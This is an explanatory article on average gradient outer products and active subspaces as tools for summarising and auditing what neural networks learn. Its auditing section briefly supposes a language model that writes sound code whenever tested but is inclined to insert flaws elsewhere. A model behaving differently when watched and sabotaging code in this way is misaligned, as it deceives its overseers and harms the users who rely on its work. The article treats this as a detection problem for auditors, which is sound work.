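# Gradient directions as summaries of what a neural network has learned

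## What are gradient directions, and why summarise a network with them?

Gradient directions are the directions along which a small change to a neural network's input, or to its internal activity, alters the network's output most. To find them, researchers differentiate the output at many inputs, combine the results into one matrix and split that matrix into its main components. This gives a list of directions, each with a number for how strongly the output responds along it, and often only the first few numbers are large. A large network has billions of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is too many to read one by one, so a short list is useful even if it omits a lot. Statisticians devised the technique to find which combinations of variables matter in a regression. Engineers use it on simulations of aircraft and batteries, and since 2022 researchers have applied it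 to what neural networks learn.

### Gradients, Jacobians and outer products

A trained network is a fixed function that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns an output f(x). If the input is a photograph, each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, and f(x) might be a score for whether the person in it wears glasses.

The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each input coordinate changes:

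∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

Near x, the gradient gives a straight-line approximation to the network. For a small step v, f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v, where the dot means "multiply matching coordinates and add the results". If the input moves along a direction u, a vector of length one, the output changes at the rate ∇f(x)·u, called the directional derivative along u. Software computes the exact gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Training already relies on the same routine, so computing the gradients takes little compute.

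A classifier with one score per class has several outputs and therefore several gradients. Stacked as rows, they form the Jacobian, J(x).

The outer product of a gradient with itself, ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ, is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th rate times the j-th rate. (The ᵀ, for transpose, turns a column of numbers into a row.) The mean of these tables over a dataset of n inputs is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

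G = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ

A diagonal entry of G is the average squared gradient for one input feature, as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two inputs tend to change the output in the same direction and negative when they tend to change it in opposite directions. For several outputs, JᵀJ replaces the single outer product. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020) made this extension for multiclass classification. The result is the sum of the separate outputs' matrices, so an output with a large numerical scale can dominate it.

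An eigenvector of G is a direction w that G scales without turning, Gw = λw, and the eigenvalue λ is the scale factor. G has d such directions at right angles to one another, and none of their eigenvalues is negative. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) shows that each eigenvalue equals the mean squared directional derivative along its eigenvector. This follows because λ = wᵀGw, which is the average of (∇f(x)·w)². The leading directions, those with the largest eigenvalues, are therefore the ones along which the output changes fastest in the mean-square sense. Engineers call the space spanned by these leading directions the active subspace. An eigenvalue of exactly zero means that the output does not change along that direction.

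### A worked example

An example is the function f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², with three independent inputs that each follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, variance one). The third input has no effect on f.

The gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) · (1, 1, 0). At the point (1, 1, 0) it equals (4, 4, 0), and at (−1, −1, 0) it equals (−4, −4, 0). The sum x₁ + x₂ is positive as often as it is negative, so over the whole distribution the gradients cancel and their mean is (0, 0, 0). An analyst who averaged the gradients would wrongly conclude that no input matters, when x₁ and x₂ both do.

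Outer products do not cancel in this way, because multiplying a gradient by itself removes its sign. Here each outer product is 4(x₁ + x₂)² times the table with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The average of (x₁ + x₂)² is 2, because the variances of independent inputs add, so the AGOP has rows (8, 8, 0), (8, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by (1, 1, 0) gives (16, 16, 0), so (1, 1, 0)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 16. The other two eigenvalues are zero, along (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). The output therefore depends only on the sum of the first two inputs, and raising x₁ while lowering x₂ by the same amount does not change it.

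The off-diagonal entries distinguish this function from √2(x₁² + x₂²), which has the same diagonal, 8, 8 and 0, but zeros off the diagonal and two eigenvalues of 8. Ranking the inputs individually would not separate the two functions, although x₁ and x₂ act only through their sum in the first and independently in the second. Principal component analysis of the inputs, the usual way of finding the main directions in a dataset, would not separate them either, because it looks for the directions in which the data vary most, and these inputs vary equally in all directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) likewise point out in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* that moving along a principal component of the data need not change the function's value much.

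The summary loses information, even about f. The linear function 2√2(x₁ + x₂) has the same AGOP as (x₁ + x₂)². The AGOP shows which direction the output responds to most and how strongly it responds on average, but not whether the output rises, falls or curves along that direction. Plotting the output against position along the leading direction can show this. *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model* (Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli, 2018) does so for a solar cell's maximum power, where one combination of five parameters dominates. Some functions also have no short list of important directions. For example, every eigenvalue is the same for the squared distance from the origin, ‖x‖², with inputs spread uniformly over a cube (Constantine and Diaz, 2015, *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*).

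### One prediction or the whole function

A gradient at a single input is a local explanation of one prediction. It can show, for instance, which pixels in a photograph would change its score if they changed slightly. In the example, the gradient at (1, −1, 0) is zero, so to first order, no small change to any input affects the output at that point. This is a poor guide to the function as a whole. Constantine and Diaz observe more generally that a derivative is informative about only one setting of the inputs, and that averaging squared derivatives over many settings gives a global measure.

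Even a global summary still depends on the choice of inputs. The solar-cell study notes that the eigenvectors and eigenvalues change if the analyst weights the inputs differently. In an extreme case, if the dataset held only points with x₂ = −x₁, every gradient of (x₁ + x₂)² would be zero, and so would the AGOP. Any summary of this kind leaves out responses that the network doesn't show on the dataset.

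### What an auditor wants

An auditor here is anyone who has to judge whether a trained model is fit to use. Auditors usually start with the model's score on a test set, but the score doesn't show which inputs the model relies on, and two models with equal scores may rely on quite different ones.

Some of those inputs may be shortcuts, features that go along with the right answer in the available data but aren't what the model is supposed to detect. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, deliberately created one by training a network to tell trucks from planes after adding a small star to the upper left corner of every picture, gold for trucks and black for planes. When they drew the diagonal of the AGOP as an image, it was bright at the star and almost nowhere else. They also found that a network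 trained to classify photographs of faces by whether the person wore lipstick relied on the eyes, a shortcut nobody had planted. Ordinary test photographs would not have exposed either shortcut, because the shortcuts work on them too.

Hidden dispositions, tendencies that don't show in the outputs an auditor sees, are the hardest to find. For example, a language model might write sound code in every test but still be inclined to insert a flaw elsewhere. Auditors hope to find signs of such a tendency in the model's internal activity before it shows up in behaviour.

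In each case the auditor also has to be able to interpret the answer. A direction in pixel space is itself a picture, so a person can look at it. Constantine and Diaz ask what a climate scientist should make of learning that three times a cloud parameter plus two times a radiation parameter is an important combination. Directions inside a language model are harder to interpret, because their coordinates don't have names as those parameters do.

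### Responding to a feature and computing with it

Gradients of the output with respect to the input give direct evidence about a network's behaviour, meaning which output f gives for which input, but they do not establish the internal steps, or mechanism, by which the network computes that output.

In the worked example, one program could add x₁ and x₂ and square the sum, while another could compute x₁², x₂² and 2x₁x₂ separately and add the three. Both give the same output for every input, so they have the same gradient everywhere and the same AGOP, with leading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. But only the first program computes x₁ + x₂, so an auditor can't tell from the leading direction whether a program computes that sum internally.

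Neural networks can also compute the same function with different weights. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units can reproduce the function x₁ if one has weights pointing along the x₁ axis, the other has weights pointing the opposite way, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. Four units can reproduce it without any of their weights pointing along that axis. One pair computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, the other computes (x₁ − x₂)/2, and x₂ cancels when the network adds them. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks with four or more units have infinitely many such misaligned solutions that fit a linear target exactly. Since these solutions all compute the same function, no summary of its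 input gradients can distinguish them.

In practice, training may not use all of that freedom. The same work proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, if it starts from small enough weights, brings every unit close to the target direction or its opposite. This theorem tells us a fair amount about the mechanism in this setting, but it is a result about training and does not rely on the finished network's input gradients. How the computation is divided among the units still depends on the random starting weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a broader link between gradients and internals, the neural feature ansatz, which holds that a trained layer's weights amplify the same directions that the AGOP at that layer picks out.

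For some decisions, an auditor needs only the behavioural claim. An auditor who learns that a lipstick detector relies on the eyes can reject it without knowing how it processes them. Auditors are more likely to need to know the mechanism when they want to predict what the model will do on inputs unlike any in the dataset, or after someone edits its weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Gradients are harder to use with a language model's input than with an image's pixels, because text reaches the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers therefore usually take gradients with respect to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

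A transformer processes text through a sequence of layers. At each token position it keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, compares it to a shared memory. The vector holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, but by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. A fixed matrix, called the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

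All the earlier definitions still apply if we cut the model at some layer and treat everything after the cut as the function, with the residual stream at the cut as its input. A logit then has a gradient with respect to that vector, and the final residual stream has a Jacobian with respect to it. Anthropic's method, the Jacobian lens, averages these Jacobians over many texts and uses the unembedding to express the result in words, which deals with the problem that the coordinates have no names. Because it averages the Jacobians rather than their outer products, effects that change sign from one text to another can cancel, as the gradients of (x₁ + x₂)² did.

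### Where the method came from

The statisticians who first used gradients in this way had a harder problem than anyone with a trained network, because they had noisy observations and no formula for f. They had to estimate every gradient from neighbouring data points, and with many variables a point has few close neighbours. *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction* (Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues, 2001) starts from the idea of applying principal component analysis to the gradients, and cites 1993 work by Samarov for interpreting the first eigenvector as the direction in which f varies most. Its own contribution was to alternate between estimating the gradients and estimating the directions. A rough estimate of the directions shows along which ones f is nearly flat, and averaging over longer distances along those gives better gradients for the next round.

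The outer-product-of-gradients estimator in Xia's *A Constructive Approach to the Estimation of Dimension Reduction Directions* fits a straight-line model around each data point, takes its slope as the gradient, averages the outer products of these gradients and keeps the top eigenvectors. It also detects variables that affect only the spread of the response and not its mean. Mukherjee, Wu and Zhou (2010), in *Learning gradients on manifolds*, studied the problem in machine learning, for data that have far more variables than observations but lie near a low-dimensional curved surface. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, obtained faster convergence by smoothing the function first, without the strict assumptions about the inputs that some earlier estimators required.

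Engineers reached the same matrix through simulations, where f is a program they can run and often differentiate. Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis introduced the phrase "active subspace", and Constantine, Dow and Wang developed a theory with error bounds. Researchers then applied the method to scramjets, lithium-ion batteries and the spread of Ebola.

Cui and colleagues computed active subspaces inside neural image classifiers in 2019, using the gradient of the training loss, to compress the networks and attack them. They found that a few dozen directions could replace several thousand neurons at a layer, and they used the leading direction to build a single perturbation that fooled a classifier on many images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues later used the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to explain what a network has learned. They also used it to build the recursive feature machine, which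 alternates between fitting a simpler predictor and reweighting the inputs by that predictor's AGOP. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that, for certain polynomial targets, the leading directions of such a predictor can be right while its predictions are still poor.

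## What do the leading directions guarantee about the function?

An eigenvalue of the AGOP measures how fast the output changes along a direction, but an analyst who keeps only a few leading directions usually wants to know how much of the function is lost. The loss is guaranteed to be small if the dropped eigenvalues have a small sum and the inputs have a reasonably regular distribution. However, even the direction with the largest eigenvalue can account for almost none of the variation in the output. The order of the directions also depends on the units of the inputs.

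### What the eigenvalues add up to

For any direction v of length one,

vᵀGv = vᵀ E[∇f ∇fᵀ] v = E[(vᵀ∇f)(∇fᵀv)] = E[(∇f·v)²],

where E stands for the average over inputs. The middle step works because v is the same for every input and can move inside the average. So G gives the mean squared rate of change along every direction, and not only along its eigenvectors.

The same quantity equals λ₁(v·w₁)² + … + λ_d(v·w_d)², where w₁, …, w_d are the eigenvectors. The squared dot products add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It therefore cannot exceed λ₁, or λ₂ when v is at right angles to w₁. In the earlier example, (x₁ + x₂)², the x₁ axis is at 45 degrees to the leading direction, so its value is half the leading eigenvalue of 16, which is the 8 on the diagonal.

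The eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is E[‖∇f‖²], the mean squared length of the gradient. Constantine and colleagues show that the first k eigenvalues add up to the mean squared gradient within the k leading directions, and the rest to the mean squared gradient outside them. Cui and colleagues used a split like this to count the "active neurons" at a layer, adding eigenvalues until they reached 95 per cent of the total. The directions they kept account for 95 per cent of the mean squared gradient, but not necessarily 95 per cent of the output's variance or the network's accuracy.

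### Functions of a few combinations

Suppose the output depends on the d inputs only through s weighted sums of them, so f(x) = g(Ax), where A is an s × d matrix. Statisticians call this a multi-index model. Any network whose first layer has fewer units than inputs is an example, with that layer's weights as A.

By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Aᵀ∇g(Ax), so every gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of A. The AGOP is then

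G = AᵀHA, with H = E[∇g(Ax) ∇g(Ax)ᵀ].

Its range, the space spanned by the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, therefore lies inside the row space of A, and at most s eigenvalues are nonzero. Baptista, O'Reilly and Xie (2024) add in *TrIM* that under mild assumptions the range is the whole row space. If the rows of A are linearly independent, this happens exactly when H is invertible, meaning that g changes along every combination of its s arguments at some of the inputs in the average. If H isn't invertible, either A has more rows than f needs, or f uses the missing combination only where there are no data or the output has saturated.

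With one row, a single nonzero gradient is enough. Constantine and colleagues give the example exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), whose gradient points along (0.7, 0.3) everywhere.

When there are several rows, the AGOP recovers the space they span but not the rows themselves. An example is f(x) = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², with independent standard normal inputs, possibly including a thousand more that have no effect. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues all lie in the plane of x₁ and x₂, where the AGOP is the matrix with rows (20, 12) and (12, 8). Its eigenvalues there are about 27.4 and 0.58, and the leading direction is about (0.85, 0.53), which lies between the formula's two directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. The AGOP's eigenvectors must be orthogonal, but the features in a formula need not be, so reading off a network's features one eigenvector at a time may give mixtures of them.

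### The cost of dropping directions

In a trained network the trailing eigenvalues are usually small rather than zero. To see what dropping them costs, split each input into y, its coordinates along the k directions kept, and z, its coordinates along the others. The best estimate of f from y alone, in the mean-square sense, is the average of f over all inputs with that y. If F denotes this estimate, the bound that Constantine and colleagues proved is

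E[(f − F)²] ≤ C (λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d).

The proof starts by fixing y. The output f then varies only with z, and its average is F, so the mean squared error at that y is the variance of f over z. A Poincaré inequality, a standard result that a function with gentle slopes can't vary much, shows that this variance is at most a constant C times the mean squared gradient with respect to z. Averaging over y gives the mean squared gradient along the dropped directions, which is the sum of their eigenvalues.

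For the function x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², C is 1, so dropping the second direction gives a mean squared error of at most 0.58. The actual error is 0.29 and the output variance is 14, so the leading direction alone explains 98 per cent of the variance.

The constant C depends on how the inputs are distributed. It is 1 for standard normal inputs because, as *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) explains, fixing some directions leaves the others standard normal. For general normal inputs it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, according to Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (2019). For uniform inputs on a bounded convex region it is at most (diameter/π)². (They print this without the square, but stretching the inputs tenfold leaves the output's variance unchanged and divides squared gradients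 by 100, so C must grow with the square of the region's size.) The conditions in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks* (2021) also cover densities on a bounded convex region that stay between two positive limits.

Teixeira Parente and colleagues also corrected the original theorem, which treated C as a property of the input distribution alone. C depends on the distribution of z given y, which depends on the directions the analyst keeps and therefore on f. With independent, exponentially distributed inputs, C can be arbitrarily large. They derived a replacement bound for such cases, but it shrinks more slowly than the original as the dropped eigenvalues shrink.

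Photographs and a neural network's activations don't obviously meet any of these conditions. Suppose the inputs form two separate clusters, and f is flat on each but higher on one than on the other. Then every gradient on the data is zero but the output's variance is not, so no finite C satisfies the bound. Cui and colleagues applied the bound to the hidden layers of image classifiers after checking that the loss is smooth enough and the activations are bounded, but they did not check how the activations are distributed. For a network, the bound is a good reason to try a small number of directions, but the error still has to be measured.

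### A leading direction that hardly matters

Even where the bound holds, the leading eigenvectors minimise the upper bound on the error, not the error itself, as *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) states.

The two can come apart badly. Let

f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂),

with x₁ and x₂ independent and uniform on [0, 2π]. The graph is a steady slope in x₁ with a fine ripple in x₂. The derivatives are 1 and 5 cos(50x₂). The mean of the squared cosine is 1/2 and the mean of the cosine is zero, so the AGOP is diagonal with entries 1 and 12.5, and x₂ is the leading direction by a wide margin.

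The order reverses when the inputs are ranked by their contribution to the output's variance. The x₁ term contributes (2π)²/12, or about 3.29, while the ripple in x₂ contributes 0.1²/2, or 0.005, which is about 0.15 per cent of the total. An analyst who kept only the leading direction, x₂, would lose the other 99.85 per cent.

| Direction kept | Bound on the error (C = 4) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
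| x₂, the leading direction | 4 | 3.29 |
| x₁ | 50 | 0.005 |

The bound is true in both rows, but in the second it is 10,000 times too large. The row with the smaller bound has the worse approximation.

The AGOP ranks x₂ first because differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. A sine wave of amplitude a and frequency ω has variance a²/2 and mean squared derivative a²ω²/2, so the AGOP weights the wave's variance by ω², which is 2,500 here. Whether that is a fault depends on the size of the change being studied. For a very small step, x₂ is the more powerful input, so this ranking suits someone concerned about tiny perturbations that flip a classifier's answer. But a step of size one in x₁ changes the output by 1, while the same step in x₂ changes it by at most 0.2.

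Variance-based sensitivity indices measure the effect of larger changes. An input's Sobol' total index is the output's variance when only that input varies, averaged over the values of the other inputs and divided by the output's total variance. In the example it is 0.9985 for x₁ and 0.0015 for x₂. Constantine and Diaz relate these indices to derivatives through an inequality due to Sobol' and Kucherenko, in which an input's index is at most a constant times its mean squared derivative, divided by the output's variance. A tiny mean squared derivative therefore guarantees a tiny index, but for x₂ the upper bound is about 15, which is uninformative because the index can't exceed 1.

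On smooth engineering models, the measures tend to agree. Constantine and Diaz compared them on a seven-input formula for a piston's cycle time. The Sobol' indices ranked the piston's surface area first (0.60) and the initial gas volume second (0.35), and the leading eigenvector gave the same order. The indices ranked the spring coefficient third, narrowly ahead of the piston's weight, while the eigenvector ranked the weight third and the spring coefficient fourth.

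Sobol' indices also have drawbacks. They describe inputs one at a time, so (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² have identical indices, 0.75 for each input, although their leading directions are at right angles. The usual estimate replaces one input at a time with a fresh random value, which takes M(d + 1) evaluations for M samples. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 inputs, a thousand samples would take about 150 million evaluations, compared with a thousand gradients for the AGOP. Most of those evaluations would be on pictures with one pixel that doesn't match the rest.

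### Units, standardising and whitening

The ranking of directions also changes when the inputs change units. If x′ = Dx, where D is a diagonal matrix of conversion factors, the chain rule divides each derivative by its factor, and the AGOP becomes

G′ = D⁻¹GD⁻¹.

The leading direction depends on the units of the inputs. If f = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs are in metres, the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere and the leading direction gives the inputs equal weight. If x₁ is instead expressed in centimetres, as x₁′, the same function is 0.01x₁′ + x₂, its gradient is (0.01, 1), and the leading direction lies within 0.6 degrees of the x₂ axis. An analyst who judged importance by the eigenvector would then conclude that x₁ barely matters.

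The function has not changed, and a given physical displacement still alters the output at the same rate. But the eigenvectors are found by comparing steps of length one, and a step of length one in x₁ is now a centimetre. Zero eigenvalues are unaffected, since a displacement that leaves the output unchanged does so in any units. The multi-index result therefore still holds after a change of units, but the order of the nonzero eigenvalues can change. Rescaling a hidden unit inside a network has the same effect, and hidden units have no standard scale.

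The choice of scale therefore determines which changes are compared. Constantine and Diaz rescale every parameter's range to [−1, 1] and treat the ranges as part of the model's definition. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) standardised the 2,162 inputs of their forecasting networks, which combine sea temperatures, currents and the depth of a warm surface layer. Standardising divides each input by its standard deviation, which multiplies the derivative with respect to that input by the same amount. A step of length one along an axis then changes that input by one standard deviation, and an input that hardly varies in the data ranks lower. Standardising would not help with the ripple, because x₁ and x₂ have the same standard deviation in that example.

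Whitening also removes the correlations between inputs. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the whitened inputs are Σ^(−1/2)x and the AGOP becomes Σ^(1/2)GΣ^(1/2). A step of length one in any direction, including combinations of inputs, now means one standard deviation of the data. Neighbouring pixels usually brighten together, for example, so whitening gives less weight to a pattern that brightens one and darkens the next. It also brings the eigenvalues closer to variances. For a linear function, the single nonzero eigenvalue equals the output's variance, and for normally distributed inputs, C becomes 1.

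However, whitening gives less weight to directions in which the data vary little, and these may be the ones an auditor is worried about. Each eigenvector w also corresponds to two vectors in the original input space. Moving an input along w shifts it in the direction Σ^(1/2)w, while measuring its position along w takes a weighted sum with weights Σ^(−1/2)w. When the inputs are correlated, these two vectors can look quite different.

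### Which output to differentiate

A classifier has at least three outputs to differentiate: the logit, the probability and the loss. For two classes, with a single logit z and probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the chain rule gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇z. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, and its gradient is (p − t)∇z, where t is the true label, 1 or 0. The three gradients at any one input therefore lie along the same line, and the choice of output affects only how much each input counts in the average.

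| Prediction | Probability of the true class | Weight, logit | Weight, probability | Weight, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Confident and right | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

An AGOP of the probability mostly describes inputs near the decision boundary. An AGOP of the loss, which Cui and colleagues used, mostly describes inputs where the model is wrong or uncertain, and it needs labels. An AGOP of the logit doesn't weight inputs by the model's confidence, so it seems the better default for finding what a classifier generally relies on. If f depends on only one direction, all three give that same direction.

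With more classes, there are more ways to choose the outputs. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* uses the class probabilities. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018) extends the error bound to functions with several outputs. If the outputs are raw logits, a direction can have a large eigenvalue even if moving along it only adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean logit first prevents this. For comparing two classes, such as trucks and planes, the difference between their logits is a single output that also avoids the problem.

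### Which inputs, and how many

The AGOP of a mixed dataset is the average of its groups' AGOPs, weighted by group size. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the data gets 1 per cent of the weight, so its directions can be missing from the leading ones unless its gradients are large. An auditor interested in a particular group should compute a separate AGOP for it.

How many inputs are enough depends on the eigenvalues. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, proved that the number of random samples sufficient to estimate λₖ to within a fraction ε is proportional to

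(L²/λ₁) · (λ₁/λₖ)² · log(d)/ε²,

where L is the largest gradient length. The number of inputs enters only through its logarithm, which is good news for images. Small eigenvalues are expensive, though: one that is 100 times smaller than λ₁ calls for 10,000 times as many samples. So are functions with a few gradients much larger than the rest, because L² is then far above λ₁.

Accurate eigenvalues do not ensure accurate directions. If the estimated matrix has a relative error of ε, and ε is small compared with the gap, Constantine and Gleich bound the distance between the true and estimated k-dimensional subspaces by

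4λ₁ε/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means that some direction in one subspace is at right angles to the whole of the other. Suppose λ₁ is 10 and ε is 1 per cent. With a gap of 5 the distance is at most 0.08. With a gap of 0.5 the limit is 0.8, which is almost no assurance. They therefore recommend cutting the list at a large gap, whereas the 95 per cent rule of Cui and colleagues may cut it anywhere. If there is no gap, a cut can be arbitrary even with perfect estimates. For the squared distance from the origin, whose eigenvalues are all equal, Constantine and Diaz show that a score based on one eigenvector can rate an input as irrelevant although the function treats every input alike.

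Errors in the directions also cost more than the dropped eigenvalues would suggest. Constantine and colleagues show that if the eigenvectors are off by ε, the error bound becomes

C (ε√(λ₁ + … + λₖ) + √(λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d))².

If the kept eigenvalues add up to 100 and the dropped ones add up to 0.01, an ε of 0.05 raises the bound from 0.01C to 0.36C.

L and the true eigenvalues are unknown in practice, so Constantine and Gleich suggest a rule of thumb of between 2 and 10 times k log(d) samples for examining the first k eigenvalues. For ten eigenvalues and 150,528 inputs, that is roughly 240 to 1,200 gradients. To check the result, they redraw the same number of gradients from the sample with replacement, between 100 and 10,000 times, and look at how much the eigenvalues and the subspace change. This bootstrap can't reveal a region of inputs that the sample missed. It also can't correct for the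 zero eigenvalues that come from having fewer gradients than inputs. N gradients span at most N dimensions, so with 1,000 gradients and 150,528 inputs, at least 149,528 of the estimated eigenvalues are zero whatever the function is.

All this assumes exact gradients. An auditor who can only query a model can estimate each derivative by moving one input slightly up and then slightly down, which takes 2d evaluations per point for d inputs. Baptista and colleagues, working from data alone, first fit a type of random forest and then take these differences on the fitted forest.

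### When the matrix is too large to store

For the El Niño forecasts, Hui and colleagues used the gradients at all of the roughly 360,000 training examples. Building the matrix and finding its eigenvectors took about three minutes on four processor cores. But the matrix has d² entries, where d is the number of input variables. With 150,528 input variables, that is 22.7 billion numbers, or about 90 gigabytes at single precision.

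With a modest number of gradients, we don't need to build the d-by-d matrix. Constantine and colleagues make the N gradients the columns of a matrix, divide it by √N, and compute its singular value decomposition, a factorisation that yields the same eigenvectors. The work then involves only an N-by-N matrix.

For many gradients and many inputs, Hui and colleagues point to two approximations. Frequent Directions reads the gradients once and keeps a small table of, say, 200 rows. Each time the table fills up, the algorithm rotates its contents into their main directions, shrinks them all by the same amount in squared length so that the weakest disappear, and uses the free rows for new gradients. The Nyström method needs only products of G with a few vectors. Each product Gv is the average of ∇f(∇f·v), which requires no large matrix. If the columns of Ω are random vectors, the approximation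 is

G ≈ (GΩ)(ΩᵀGΩ)⁻¹(GΩ)ᵀ.

Multiplying the random vectors by G several times pulls them towards the leading directions and improves the result, but each multiplication requires another pass through the gradients.

The error bound uses the sum of the trailing eigenvalues, which neither approximation computes. All the eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the gradient, which takes one running total to compute, so subtracting the estimated leading eigenvalues from it gives an estimate of the trailing sum. Both methods err by underestimating eigenvalues, so this estimate is, if anything, too large, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

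## Do the directions match what the weights have learned?

The AGOP at a network's input depends only on the function that the network computes. Each layer's weights also have leading directions, the ones that the layer amplifies most. In many trained networks, these directions lie close to the leading directions of the AGOP at the same layer. Gradient descent tends to produce this match when the starting weights are small, but some networks fit their data well even though their weights and their AGOP have almost nothing in common.

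### The neural feature matrix and the ansatz

In a fully connected network, layer i takes a vector hᵢ, multiplies it by a weight matrix Wᵢ and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each entry of the result. For the first layer, h₁ is the input x itself. The layer's neural feature matrix is WᵢᵀWᵢ. For any direction v of length one,

vᵀWᵢᵀWᵢv = ‖Wᵢv‖²,

so the matrix gives the squared factor by which the layer stretches each direction of its input. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions the layer amplifies most. A direction with eigenvalue zero has no effect on anything the layer passes on.

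To get the AGOP at the same layer, cut the network just before layer i and let fᵢ be everything from there to the output, as a function of hᵢ. Then

Gᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∇fᵢ(hᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ∇fᵢ(hᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾))ᵀ.

Both matrices have one row and one column for each entry of hᵢ, so we can compare them directly. In 2022 Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that in a trained network they are proportional at every layer:

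WᵢᵀWᵢ ∝ Gᵢ.

This is the neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess used as a starting point.) A looser version is WᵢᵀWᵢ ∝ Gᵢˢ for some power s > 0. Gᵢˢ has the same eigenvectors as Gᵢ, with each eigenvalue raised to the power s. In both versions, the weights and the AGOP share their leading directions in the same order, but only the original version also makes the relative strengths of those directions equal.

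In practice the match is approximate, and *K-Inverse-RFM* states the ansatz as a high correlation between the matrices. Researchers measure the match with two scores. Cosine similarity multiplies corresponding entries, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two matrices' norms. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each matrix's average from its entries.

### The 2022 experiments

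Radhakrishnan and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) trained networks with five hidden layers on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. At the first layer, the Pearson correlation between the neural feature matrix and the AGOP was 0.993 for detecting a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for a necktie, 0.998 for a smile and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. The top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked the same when drawn as pictures.

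The agreement was less consistent in deeper layers. The table gives the correlations for two of the face tasks and for a network that reads house numbers in street photographs.

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.595 |

On 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. On the image tasks, the trained neural feature matrices correlated with the starting ones at 0.43 or less, so the match does not come from the random starting weights.

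For these figures, the researchers subtracted the starting weights from the final ones before forming the neural feature matrix. This hardly matters at the first layer of the image networks, because they had set the starting weights there to about a millionth. At the deeper layers, the figures describe how the weights changed during training, and the full weight matrices may match less well.

Agreement was also weaker in networks that learn features less. A very wide network, or one with large starting weights, can fit its training data while its weights barely move. On the tabular tasks, the correlation was lower for wider networks and for larger starting weights. In the extreme case, the first layer stays frozen at its random values and only later layers train. The first layer's neural feature matrix is then unrelated to the task, but the AGOP still depends on what the later layers have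 learned.

### How gradient descent brings the two together

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz in some simple cases. Suppose the first layer starts at zero and the network trains on a single example x. Each gradient step adds some column vector times xᵀ to the weights, so after any number of steps W = αxᵀ for some vector α. The neural feature matrix is then a multiple of xxᵀ. Every input gradient is Wᵀ times another vector, which makes it a multiple of x, so the AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ. With several examples, this argument covers only the first step. A more general theorem in the same paper covers deep ReLU networks, but it averages over random, infinitely wide later layers. It also holds for any first-layer weights, trained or not, so it doesn't explain what training contributes.

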